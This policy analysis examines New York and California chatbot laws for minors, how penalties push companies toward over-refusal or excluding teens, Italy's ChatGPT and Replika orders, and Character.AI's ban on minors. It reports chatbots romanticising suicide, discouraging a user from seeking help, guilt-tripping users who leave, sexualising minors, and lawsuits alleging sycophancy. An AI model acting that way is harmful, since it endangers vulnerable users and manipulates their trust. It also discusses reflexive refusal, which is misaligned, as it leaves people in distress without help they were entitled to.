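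California has a similar problem on a smaller scale. SB 243 exempts a video game character only if it is limited to talking about the game and cannot discuss mental health or self-harm. Without these conditions, a company could call its companion chatbot a game and avoid the law. But the conditions also encourage over-refusal by exempting developers whose chatbots cannot respond to a child in trouble. Legislators could fix this by adding a sentence that allows an exempt chatbot to direct a user to help on any subject.

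A narrower definition would exempt the tutor, but it might also exempt a general assistant that a lonely teenager confides in. New York's 2025 law tries to distinguish the two by what they do. It covers a system only if it simulates a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A company can avoid the law by removing any one of those features, which is roughly what a legislator would want.

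Industry groups doubt that the line is so clear. When AB 1064 borrowed this definition, the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that it might cover effectively all chatbots (CCIA, 2025). One of the association's examples was a chatbot that prompts children to journal about their feelings, a practice therapists often recommend.

### Vague words about harmless and serious things

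An early draft of New York's bill, the State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), barred a chatbot from putting flattery ahead of the user's safety, but the final text bars flattery of any kind. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that several categories leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

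This vagueness probably does little harm in the case of flattery, because the easiest way to comply is to train or instruct the model to praise less. A child whose chatbot tutor says "correct" instead of "brilliant" loses very little and may even benefit.

Vague rules about health are more worrying. New York bars replies that "facilitate" self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse. A 15-year-old who asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller is safe to take may have a headache, or she may be thinking of an overdose. The company could pay for clinicians and testing to find an answer that is safe in both cases, but having the chatbot refuse is cheaper, and neither state penalises refusing a question like this one.

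Opponents of AB 1064 made the same argument about dieting. Weight-loss advice could help one teenager and encourage another's eating disorder, and the chatbot would have no information about the disorder unless the user had mentioned it. The coalition also asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real, since the bill would have barred putting a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. No prosecutor would have brought a case over the Santa answer, but the dieting example is serious.

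New York's law makes this worse by barring a chatbot from using anything a minor said about their health, or about other personal matters, in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. If a girl mentions on Monday that she has stopped eating, and on Wednesday asks for a very low-calorie lunch, the chatbot must answer without using what she said on Monday. The rule makes it harder for a company to build an intimate profile of a child, which is a reasonable aim. California's law has the same aim but lets a chatbot use the information needed "to ensure the child's safety". This difference between the two laws may be the one most likely to matter to a child at risk, and New York could copy California's wording without weakening the rest of its rule.

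Clearer definitions would reduce over-refusal elsewhere too. California says its list does not prevent a chatbot from giving a child age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying or other unsafe circumstances. There is no equivalent sentence for eating disorders, drugs or depression, although "unsafe circumstances" might cover some of these. New York's attorney general can issue regulations, and could use them to publish examples of acceptable answers to difficult questions. Company lawyers could much more easily approve an answer that resembled an official example.

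### A fine for every bad reply

The calculation that led Craigslist to close its personals section also applies to chatbots. Suppose that a company earns one cent from each conversation with a child in New York. A single maximum fine would then wipe out the earnings from

$25,000 ÷ $0.01 = 2.5 million conversations

If only one in ten of those 2.5 million conversations contained something a strict reader would call flattery, there would be 250,000 possible violations. The law does not define a violation, so it is unclear whether the attorney general would count replies, conversations or children, and the company would depend on her restraint.

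She will probably show restraint. The fine is a maximum, her office has limited staff, and it would gain nothing by prosecuting a homework app for being too encouraging. A large company may also accept some legal risk because teenagers will later become paying customers. A start-up with a few thousand young users has less to gain from continuing to serve them and could not survive a big case. The Business Council also points out that the bill gives companies no chance to correct a mistake before being penalized.

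The penalty seems to be the provision of the New York law most likely to lead companies to exclude minors. Better safety work lowers the rate of bad replies but never brings it to zero, whereas excluding minors removes nearly all the risk of penalties. That risk also grows with every conversation, so it is highest for a child who talks to the chatbot every night. That child may be the one the chatbot is harming most or the one with nobody else to talk to.

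California's penalties are less of a threat to a careful company, even though they can grow with the number of children affected. An operator violates that part of the law by failing to take reasonable measures, so one bad reply is not automatically a violation, and money spent on safety reduces legal risk as well as danger to children.

A safe harbour would strengthen this incentive. The law could say, for instance, that a company is not liable for an isolated failure if it passed specified tests before release and fixed the problem promptly. But companies might then do only the specified tests. Someone outside the company should therefore choose them, because companies that choose their own tests may be as lenient as British platforms seem to have been in their risk assessments.

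### When the company does not know the user's age

Under COPPA, a general website is better off not knowing that a user is 11. New York's law removes that advantage for chatbots by letting an operator offer the barred features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. The operator can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are older. Read literally, the law would let the attorney general fine a company if its chatbot flattered a 50-year-old before the company had verified his age.

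A company with mostly adult customers can then realistically either give a restricted chatbot to everyone who has not passed an age check or turn those people away. The checks are cheap, but many adults refuse to take them. New York tries to reduce refusals by requiring companies to offer more than one method, including one that doesn't use government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company.

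Offering the restricted version would keep more customers, and a teenager could still get help with chemistry or ask about a rash. So the rule on unknown ages does not by itself push companies to exclude minors. But a company could face the $25,000 fine if its restricted chatbot occasionally flatters someone. Turning away everyone who has not proved they are an adult is safer for the company, so the age rule and the penalty together may lead some companies to do it. A 15-year-old who fools the age check would get the adult version without the new protections, and the company would have broken no rule unless it actually knew her age.

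California lets operators either rely on an age signal from the user's device or give every user the protections for children. Phones and computers will start sending the signal in 2027, based on what a parent enters when setting up the device. It puts the user in one of four age brackets without identifying them. Few companies would choose to treat every user as a child, because they would have to limit adults to two hours a day unless they actually knew they were adults. The signal costs operators little and spares adults from showing ID, but it is only as accurate as the parent's entry.

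The company's next decision, whether to admit children, matters more. If it admits them, it must assess risks, build the default settings and parental controls, and eventually pay for audits if it is large enough. If it bars them, SB 1119 requires little more than checking ages and publishing a description of how it does so. SB 243's crisis protocol still applies, because it covers users of every age. Newsom rejected AB 1064 for fear that companies would shut children out, then signed SB 1119, which requires less of companies that do so. The difference is that a company can serve children lawfully under SB 1119 if it makes the effort. Character.AI barred minors after lawsuits, before either state passed its 2026 law.

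Legislators could reduce this discount by creating an option between offering minors a full companion and excluding them. Companies that offer minors a plain chatbot, with no persona, no memory of personal matters and no advertising, could face lighter paperwork but still have to refer children in crisis to help. A small company could then keep its young users at low cost.

### Making a refusal cost something

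Most duties in these laws concern replies that a chatbot should not give. The main exception is the duty to make crisis referrals. Under SB 1119, a child can sue if she suffers actual harm because an operator did not follow the law's requirements for responding to suicide risk. That gives the company a reason to respond as well as to be careful. California permits chatbots to help with abuse and bullying but does not require it. The permission removes a legal fear, but a company that would rather avoid these subjects can still do so without penalty. A duty to offer a child at least one suitable source of help would change that.

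Testing could also reveal over-refusal. SB 1119 requires companies to summarise how they evaluated their chatbots for several kinds of harm, including physical harm and severe psychological harm. It defines these as harms "caused by the child's use" of the chatbot, so a company could reasonably conclude that it need not measure what happens to a child whose question the chatbot declined.

An auditor could test a chatbot much as Richardson and colleagues tested filters, using a set of dangerous requests and a set of harmless ones that contain similar words. A chatbot that refused everything would handle all the dangerous requests correctly but fail on all the harmless ones, and the public could see this if companies had to publish both failure rates.

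The figures California will collect are less useful. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. A high number could mean that the chatbot recognised many children in danger, or that it sent a helpline number to everyone who used a word like "dying", even as a figure of speech.

### Who supported the laws and who opposed them

Bereaved parents have been influential advocates. At the signing in New York, Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he intended to harm himself. More than 20 organisations and over 300 New York mental health practitioners endorsed the bill, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it. The Assembly passed it unanimously (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*).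 Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

Some supporters of California's bill wanted it to be stricter. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego asked for elements of New York's bill to be added, and a teachers' union wanted a clear ban on chatbots that simulate friendship with children. They argued that a chatbot posing as a friend is dangerous even if every reply looks harmless, because the child comes to depend on it. New York's broad ban on simulated relationships might prevent that dependence, but a list of forbidden topics would not.

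Most of the opposition on record in California came from trade associations whose members would have to pay for compliance, and some of their claims were extravagant. CCIA estimated that AB 1064, a bill on children's chatbots, could cost California between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue. It assumed that the bill would make the state miss out on most of the economic growth expected from AI. TechNet, another industry group, argued more convincingly against SB 1119 that SB 243 had only just taken effect and nobody knew whether it was working. Supporters could fairly reply that children could die while the state waits for good data.

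Industry groups also objected on free-speech grounds. CCIA argued that minors have a right to receive information and that California had already lost a Supreme Court case over violent video games. The Assembly committee's staff doubted that a chatbot's output has the same protection as human speech. In the Setzer case, a federal judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence at an early stage, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule.

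The companies were divided. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined with OpenAI in early 2026 to propose a ballot measure on chatbot safety. They put it on hold after other child-safety groups objected to its contents and the process. OpenAI can afford auditors, but the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, complained that audits and annual risk assessments would burden small companies the most. The final version of SB 1119 no longer required risk assessments every year and exempted smaller companies from audits until 2032.

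Legislators accepted other objections as well. New York's first draft would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I", let injured users sue for punitive damages, and presumed that a chatbot that encouraged self-harm had helped cause it, but the version that passed includes none of these provisions. California legislators removed punitive damages and a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk from SB 1119, according to the bill versions collected by CalMatters (2026). Some of the most alarming predictions about these laws apply to drafts that never passed.

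The critics' main prediction, that companies will shut out minors, remains plausible. Whether that would backfire depends on the child. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, some people find comfort in a chatbot during stress or loss, or when they have little human support. The analysis also cites a warning that chatbots may crowd out human relationships. Exclusion could save a boy whose chatbot was encouraging him to kill himself, but a girl who had been asking one how to tell her mother about an assault could be left with nobody to ask.

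Between January and June 2027, New York's restrictions will be in force and most of California's will not. Researchers could use this gap to compare how teenagers in the two states use chatbots, and how often those chatbots refuse harmless questions, before and after New Year. The comparison would fail if companies used the New York version nationwide, which may be the cheapest way for some of them to comply.

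## When chatbots were withdrawn: Italy's orders of 2023 and Character.AI's ban on minors

Some users have already lost a chatbot suddenly, as minors would if companies responded to the New York and California laws by shutting them out. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italians' data. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters. For some users the loss was little more than a day or two of inconvenience, but others grieved. It is much less clear how many users moved to other chatbots, or whether those chatbots were more dangerous.

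### Italy blocks ChatGPT

The authority announced its order against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. It held that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, and objected that the company did not check users' ages. Italians lost access the next day and got it back about four weeks later.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tested whether the ban affected programmers. They used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Their main measure was whether a user published a *release*, a version of a program ready for others to install. Using difference-in-differences, they compared the first Monday and Tuesday of the ban with the same days a week earlier.

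Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The average chance was 2.4%, so it fell by about half. Over the next three working days there was no detectable effect.

The drop was small in absolute terms and imprecisely measured. About 960 of the Italians listed an organisation. At the average rate they would have published about 46 times over the two days, and the estimate implies about 23 fewer. The margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 10% to one of roughly 90%. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure among programmers who listed no organisation. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the same ban, put the loss of productivity in the first week at 8.7%.

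The signs of circumvention are clearer. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries. Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected, on a 100-point scale, on the first working day of the ban and averaged 21 points higher over the week. About 9% more people connected to the anonymity network Tor through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, while use of its ordinary entry points hardly changed.

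Kreitmeir and Raschky infer that programmers lost a day or two finding a way around the block and then carried on as before. That is plausible, but they did not check whether anyone switched to another chatbot. Few good alternatives existed in April 2023, so a VPN was probably more attractive than it would be now. A VPN also does little to get around an age limit that applies in every country. A teenager whom Character.AI shut out in 2025 had to fool the age check, borrow an adult's account or use another service.

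### Replika removes erotic role-play

Replika gives each user a single companion, and about half of its users treated theirs as a romantic partner. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), Italy's February 2023 order cited reports that the app let minors see sexually inappropriate content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

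Replika tightened its age checks but also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the order, although the company may have had other reasons.

They collected 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and used software to classify the mood of each one.

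| | 1 January to 2 February 2023 | 3 to 28 February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, compared with a one-point fall over the same weeks of 2022. Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health problems and judged that 32 blamed such problems on the change to the user's companion.

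But Replika had about 2.5 million active users, and the unhappiest users were probably the most likely to post. So the posts show that the change badly upset some users, but not how many.

Those users were probably mostly adults. In two surveys that De Freitas and colleagues ran among Replika users, the average ages were 31 and the early fifties. Respondents to one survey felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, and those in the other expected to mourn it more than a favourite app or car, though less than a pet. So the removal seems to have burdened mainly adults, whom the order did not aim to protect. Minors may have been better off without sexual role-play, but nobody measured that or counted the users who left for other apps.

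On 24 March Replika let people who had signed up before February restore erotic role-play. An experiment by the same researchers suggests this was worth doing. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine the effect of an update. Those who imagined their companion had turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100 on average, but 39 if the company also let them return to the old version. The average was 8 among those who imagined no change and no such option. These are reactions to an imagined loss, and people may cope better or worse with a real one.

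In 2025 the Italian authority fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million for breaking data protection law, partly because its age checks had been inadequate.

### Character.AI shuts out minors

No law or regulator required Character.AI to exclude teenagers. In October 2024, Sewell Setzer's mother sued the company over his death. The company announced changes the same day that were meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

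Character.AI's safeguards still had serious gaps. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the news site Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide. Many of them promised "suicide prevention" in their descriptions but drew users into role-plays that romanticised suicide. When a tester said she wanted to seek help from other people, one character took offence and discouraged her from contacting a hotline.

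After more lawsuits and pressure from regulators, Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). It first limited them to two hours a day and planned to cut the limit to zero by 25 November.

To find out who was under 18, Character.AI used outside services such as Persona and its own software, which considered what kinds of characters a user chose. If a user's age was still in doubt, the company could ask for a face scan or government ID, according to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025). Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how well the age checks would work.

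Minors could still make images and reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The company also gave them "Stories", in which a user picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as the plot unfolds. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* reports that Stories does not reuse sensitive material from old chats, and that safety advocates were unconvinced by it. A structured story gives a character far less opportunity to groom a child, but it also gives the child far less opportunity to confide in the character, and some users had valued confiding most.

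Unlike Replika's users, these teenagers had four weeks' notice, but some were still distressed. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* quotes one who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days".

### Where the teenagers went

There appears to be no published estimate of how many of these teenagers moved to another chatbot. To make one, researchers would have to track the same minors across several apps, starting before the ban, much as Comscore's panel tracked American adults across pornography sites. The Australian survey that found no change in children's chatbot use after that country's social media ban can't be used to estimate this, because those children had not lost access to a chatbot.

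The nearest available evidence is Character.AI's own traffic, which did not fall. DemandSage, a business statistics website, cites Similarweb figures of 185.5 million website visits in October 2025, 181.2 million in November, 191.2 million in December and 194.4 million in January. If minors had made a tenth of the October visits (a hypothetical share) and all of them had left, monthly visits would have fallen by about 18.5 million unless adults made up the difference. Minors may have made few of the visits to begin with, passed the age check as adults, or come back for Stories. Growth in visits by adults could also have hidden their departure, and the figures exclude the phone app.

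Usage figures are also hard to interpret because the company made other unpopular changes. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a user revolt over adverts, usage limits and a smaller choice of models. An adult who left because of the adverts would look the same in the traffic data as a teenager who failed the age check.

How teenagers used Character.AI before the ban gives some idea of where they might have gone afterwards. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) studied the app's official Discord community before the ban. Of the 2,810 people who gave their age when introducing themselves, 74% were 13 to 17. Among the under-18s, 59% said they had created at least one character. Members of this community were unusually keen users, so teenagers probably made up a smaller share of the app's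 users as a whole.

Blake and colleagues also analysed 148 posts by minors. Some used the characters for comfort, others to test boundaries, and many to write stories. A 14-year-old who had made characters for role-play added, "Other times I came to them to rant and vent". No single replacement would suit all these purposes. Someone who mainly wrote fan fiction could go to Wattpad, a site for amateur fiction that several of these teenagers already used, and someone who wanted to vent could try ChatGPT. A teenager who wanted a romance would have to look for another companion app and might well end up on a worse one.

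Reddit posts show that some people switch companion apps. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of posts about romance with AI, found 137 posts about the limits of apps and moving between them. These came from ten forums, including ReplikaRefuge. One user recommended a rival app, Paradot, over Replika.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), researchers at Drexel University, studied younger users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, used a language model to find those that teenagers had probably written, and ended up with 3,930 posts about relationships with chatbots and dependence on them. One user had copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Another found the wait for access to return so unbearable that they used an AI coding tool to build their own version of the platform.

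These posts show what determined users can do. They are weak evidence about the typical teenager, who may simply have used TikTok instead. The researchers didn't verify anyone's age or count how many people had switched apps.

One new alternative for teenagers has more safeguards than Character.AI had. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). A teenager who switched to it from Character.AI might be safer. But it arrived nine months after the ban, and it doesn't offer the romance that some teenagers were looking for.

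China may provide better evidence of whether users move to obscure apps or private models when the obvious alternatives are gone, because several large apps disappeared there at about the same time. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion apps because of a rule that took effect in July 2026.

### How switching chatbots differs from switching websites

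Viewers who lost Pornhub could find similar videos on its big rivals, so hardly any moved to fringe sites. A chatbot companion is harder to replace because much of its value lies in what it remembers and how it talks. One user in the Drexel study said they could recreate a character on another service, but it would not feel like the same companion. When teenagers lose a companion, this attachment could lead some to give up chatbots altogether and others to try harder to get round the ban.

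Saved conversations matter for the same reason, and their future at Character.AI is now in doubt. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) said the company hoped to find a buyer by early December and would otherwise close the platform. Users can download their data, but a transcript does not preserve the model that produced the replies. Users may also worry about who will own their conversations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy.

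Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy partly on legal costs, but it said in its court filings that the business was unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The bankruptcy therefore doesn't show that the ban on minors ruined the company.

Friends also influence teenagers' choice of chatbot less than their choice of social network. In Australia, many teenagers returned to Instagram or Snapchat because their friends were still there. A companion chatbot works just as well if none of a teenager's friends use it, so friends are less likely to draw teenagers back to one they have given up. But teenagers can also switch to an obscure app without persuading anyone to join them, and their friends may never find out.

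Her parents would find it hard to judge the new app. Anyone can open a pornography site and see what it offers, but a chatbot's replies are private and vary between conversations. An app that chats pleasantly with a parent for ten minutes may behave very differently with a lonely child after a month of late-night conversations. The difference between a good chatbot and a bad one may therefore be both more important and harder to see than the difference between two pornography sites.

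### Smaller companion apps

The reasons that drove general websites out of sex advertising apply to chatbots too. Character.AI was an obvious target for a lawsuit because it was famous and had raised $150 million. A family that sues an app with three employees may recover nothing, and a regulator may never have heard of the app, so its owner has less reason to pay for safety tests or turn teenagers away.

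Australia's eSafety Commissioner found that two smaller companion services, Chub AI and Nomi, had not tested all their models. A company that hasn't tested a model can't know how it will reply to a 13-year-old who talks about suicide. But showing that Character.AI's ban backfired would require evidence that these services give worse replies than Character.AI, and missing tests don't prove that. Character.AI had safeguards on paper while some of its characters were romanticising suicide. Common Sense Media rates both Character.AI and Replika "Unacceptable" for under-18s, according to Robb's *AI Companions Presentation*.

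Most teenagers who switch probably choose a well-known app. The ones most likely to end up on a small app want something the big companies refuse to give minors, such as sexual role-play or a companion that acts as though it loves them. If that is right, a ban could reduce the number of teenagers with AI companions but leave a small group in more danger. Researchers would need to study heavy users separately to detect this.

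### Running a model at home

A teenager could get furthest from regulated AI by running an open-weight model on a home computer. It needs no account or age check, and no company can see the conversation. It may also lack the developer's safeguards.

The main technical limit is memory. A rough estimate is

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, plus some for the conversation. Many gaming laptops have that much. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 35 gigabytes, which is more than almost any home graphics card has. Running a model takes little skill, because free programs such as LM Studio can download one and open a chat window. Giving a character a lasting memory or a voice takes more work, and a small model may seem dull to someone used to a commercial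 companion.

For most 14-year-olds, using a website that runs the model is much easier than running it themselves. Open-weight models make such websites cheap to start, because the owner doesn't have to train a model or buy access from a company that could cut the site off for breaking its rules. I expect minors' use of these websites to matter more than their running models privately, although no good figures exist on how many do either.

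The advantage of private use is that no company can change the companion, sell the conversations or send messages asking the user to come back, but nobody can intervene in a crisis either. If a boy tells a commercial chatbot that he plans to kill himself, the company can detect it and show him a helpline number. A law that requires companies to do this doesn't affect a program running on his own computer, which will respond that way only if its developer chose to build it in.

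### Teenagers who were glad to stop

Some teenagers welcomed Character.AI's ban. The news report *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* includes comments from two of them. One wrote that they were "so mad about the ban but also so happy", because their addiction might finally be over. The other was disappointed but thought the company was right, since people of that age get addicted.

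The Drexel study shows why someone might be relieved by a ban. One user was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people for a chatbot they used almost every day. Another kept using one instead of preparing for exams. Some companion chatbots acted upset when users said they were leaving, and one user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. A teenager in that position may want to stop but be unable to, and with a ban they no longer have to make the decision themselves.

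The ban also ended some conversations that no child should have been in. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a chatbot that kept using sexual language after a user said they were underage, and another that ignored a request to stop. Even if half of the teenagers in such conversations found another companion chatbot, the ban would still have ended the conversations for the rest.

Other posts in the same study describe what users lost. One user, a minor, could no longer use an app they had relied on to manage their mental health. Another had tried out different pronouns in a chat, which felt less awkward than doing so with a person, and came to understand their gender better. Several users wanted companies to block sexual material and set sensible limits for younger people, but keep everything else available. California's law now requires something close to this, and Character.AI had tried a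 version of it for a year before abandoning it.

Teenagers disagree about how much protection they need. In March 2025, members of Character.AI's Discord community held a poll on the youngest age at which someone should use the app unsupervised. Of about 4,000 voters, 57% chose 17, according to Blake and colleagues. Some voters were presumably adults who blamed minors for the app's stricter filters, but with so many teenagers in the community, the voters were unlikely to all be adults.

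## Chatbots and people in distress: refusals, crisis messages and help-seeking

A company can keep a chatbot open to everyone but have it refuse to talk about suicide, drugs or abuse. Someone who had been confiding in it about one of these subjects can then no longer use it for the conversations they needed. How much that matters depends on how good the chatbot's answer would have been and whether the person has anyone better to ask.

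### How many people confide in chatbots

Estimates of how many children and teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or companionship range from nearly 3% to nearly two-thirds. In *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, nearly 3% of pupils in England said they had used an AI platform for mental health support in the past year, according to Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026). But the Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* put the figure at one in four among nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. The highest figure comes from a survey of 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly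 two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for companionship or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the survey questions. One 15-year-old told NPR that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" He would count as a user in a survey about stress, but he might not think of those chats as mental health support.

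Two surveys of Americans aged 12 to 21, by largely the same team, suggest that more young people are asking AI for advice when they feel sad, angry or nervous. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reported that 13.1% had done so in February and March 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reported 19.2% that November. Some of the rise may be due to wording, since the later survey seems to have added "stressed" to the list of feelings. The share of all respondents who sought such advice at least monthly hardly changed, at 8.6% in the first survey and 8.2% in the second, though among users it fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. So the growth was apparently among people who ask less than once a month.

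KFF (2026), formerly the Kaiser Family Foundation, found that 16% of American adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, including 28% of those under 30. The share was 30% among uninsured adults and 14% among insured adults.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated from users' conversations that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week, as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* pointed out.

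The true number could be quite different. Some people in danger never say so explicitly, and detection software makes mistakes. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.15%.

### Whether they also talk to people

Young people who ask chatbots for help are more likely than others to have sought professional help. In the November 2025 survey, 27.7% of those who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician had also asked a chatbot, compared with 19.2% of the whole sample. But only about a fifth of the sample had seen a physician about it, which implies that roughly 70% of the chatbot users had not discussed their mental health with a physician in the past six months.

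McBain and colleagues found that most (63.3%) had also told nobody about their chatbot use, while 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% a trusted adult. Therapists may not know either. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of first-year psychology students, 35 of the 42 chatbot users who had ever had therapy had not told their therapist that they used chatbots.

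It is harder to establish whether chatbots replace human help. Sandle reports that the English pupils mostly used AI in addition to other support. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults under 50 who used AI for mental health support every week and had seen a professional at some point. Of these, 28% said they had seen professionals less often since starting to use AI, 14% said more often, and the rest said about the same.

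That may not show even modest substitution, because two-thirds of these people had already stopped seeing a professional. Someone who finished therapy for ordinary reasons and later took up ChatGPT could truthfully answer "less often". Among those still in counselling, the pattern reversed, with 26% going more often and 16% less. The results for the heaviest AI users are more worrying, because half of them (42 of 83) were seeing professionals less often, and people with suicidal thoughts were more likely to be heavy users. The sample came from a commercial online panel, so none of these figures describes Americans in general.

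### What the lawsuits are about

The families of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer sued over what chatbots had said to their sons. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, making similar allegations on a larger scale. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) also reports the allegation that ChatGPT coached people to commit suicide. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system is perfect.

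No court has ruled on these claims, all of which concern harmful answers, but they already affect what a cautious company will do. If a chatbot refuses to talk to a suicidal girl and she finds nobody else, her parents may never learn of the conversation, and they would have a much weaker case if they did. The claims therefore push companies towards refusal, much as FOSTA-SESTA pushed platforms to delete ads rather than check them.

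### From a message to a response

When someone tells a chatbot that they want to die, the software first has to detect it. The chatbot's own model may do this, or a separate program may score each message for risk. Either can miss a hint that makes sense only alongside something the user wrote an hour earlier. Once the software detects a risk, the chatbot can decline to discuss the subject, show a helpline number, or keep talking supportively while encouraging the person to contact someone. The company can also alert a parent or the police.

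OpenAI trains ChatGPT to keep talking with people in distress and to direct them to professional help. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the company also began passing some conversations that showed acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which OpenAI said followed safety guidelines more consistently. An update that October raised the share of acceptable replies from 77% to 91% on a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, by a standard OpenAI set itself with advice from clinicians. Clinicians who rated replies independently agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so some experts will object to a company's replies even when it tries hard to get them right.

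Chatbots have also been poor at judging how serious a case is. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that, in cases involving military veterans, older models rated the most urgent cases lower than mental health professionals did and the least urgent cases higher. One of the models, GPT-4o, recommended hospital for every veteran.

### Fifteen false alarms for each real one

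Detection is difficult mainly because so few users are in danger at any one time. Suppose that a chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users and that 1,500 of them are at risk of suicide. Its detector catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. (These figures are illustrative, although 1,500 in a million matches OpenAI's 0.15%.) In a week it produces

1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350 true alarms

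998,500 × 0.02 = 19,970 false alarms

The detector misses 150 people at risk, and only 6% of its alarms are correct. To make half of them correct without missing more people at risk, the company would have to wrongly flag less than 0.14% of other users, down from 2%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

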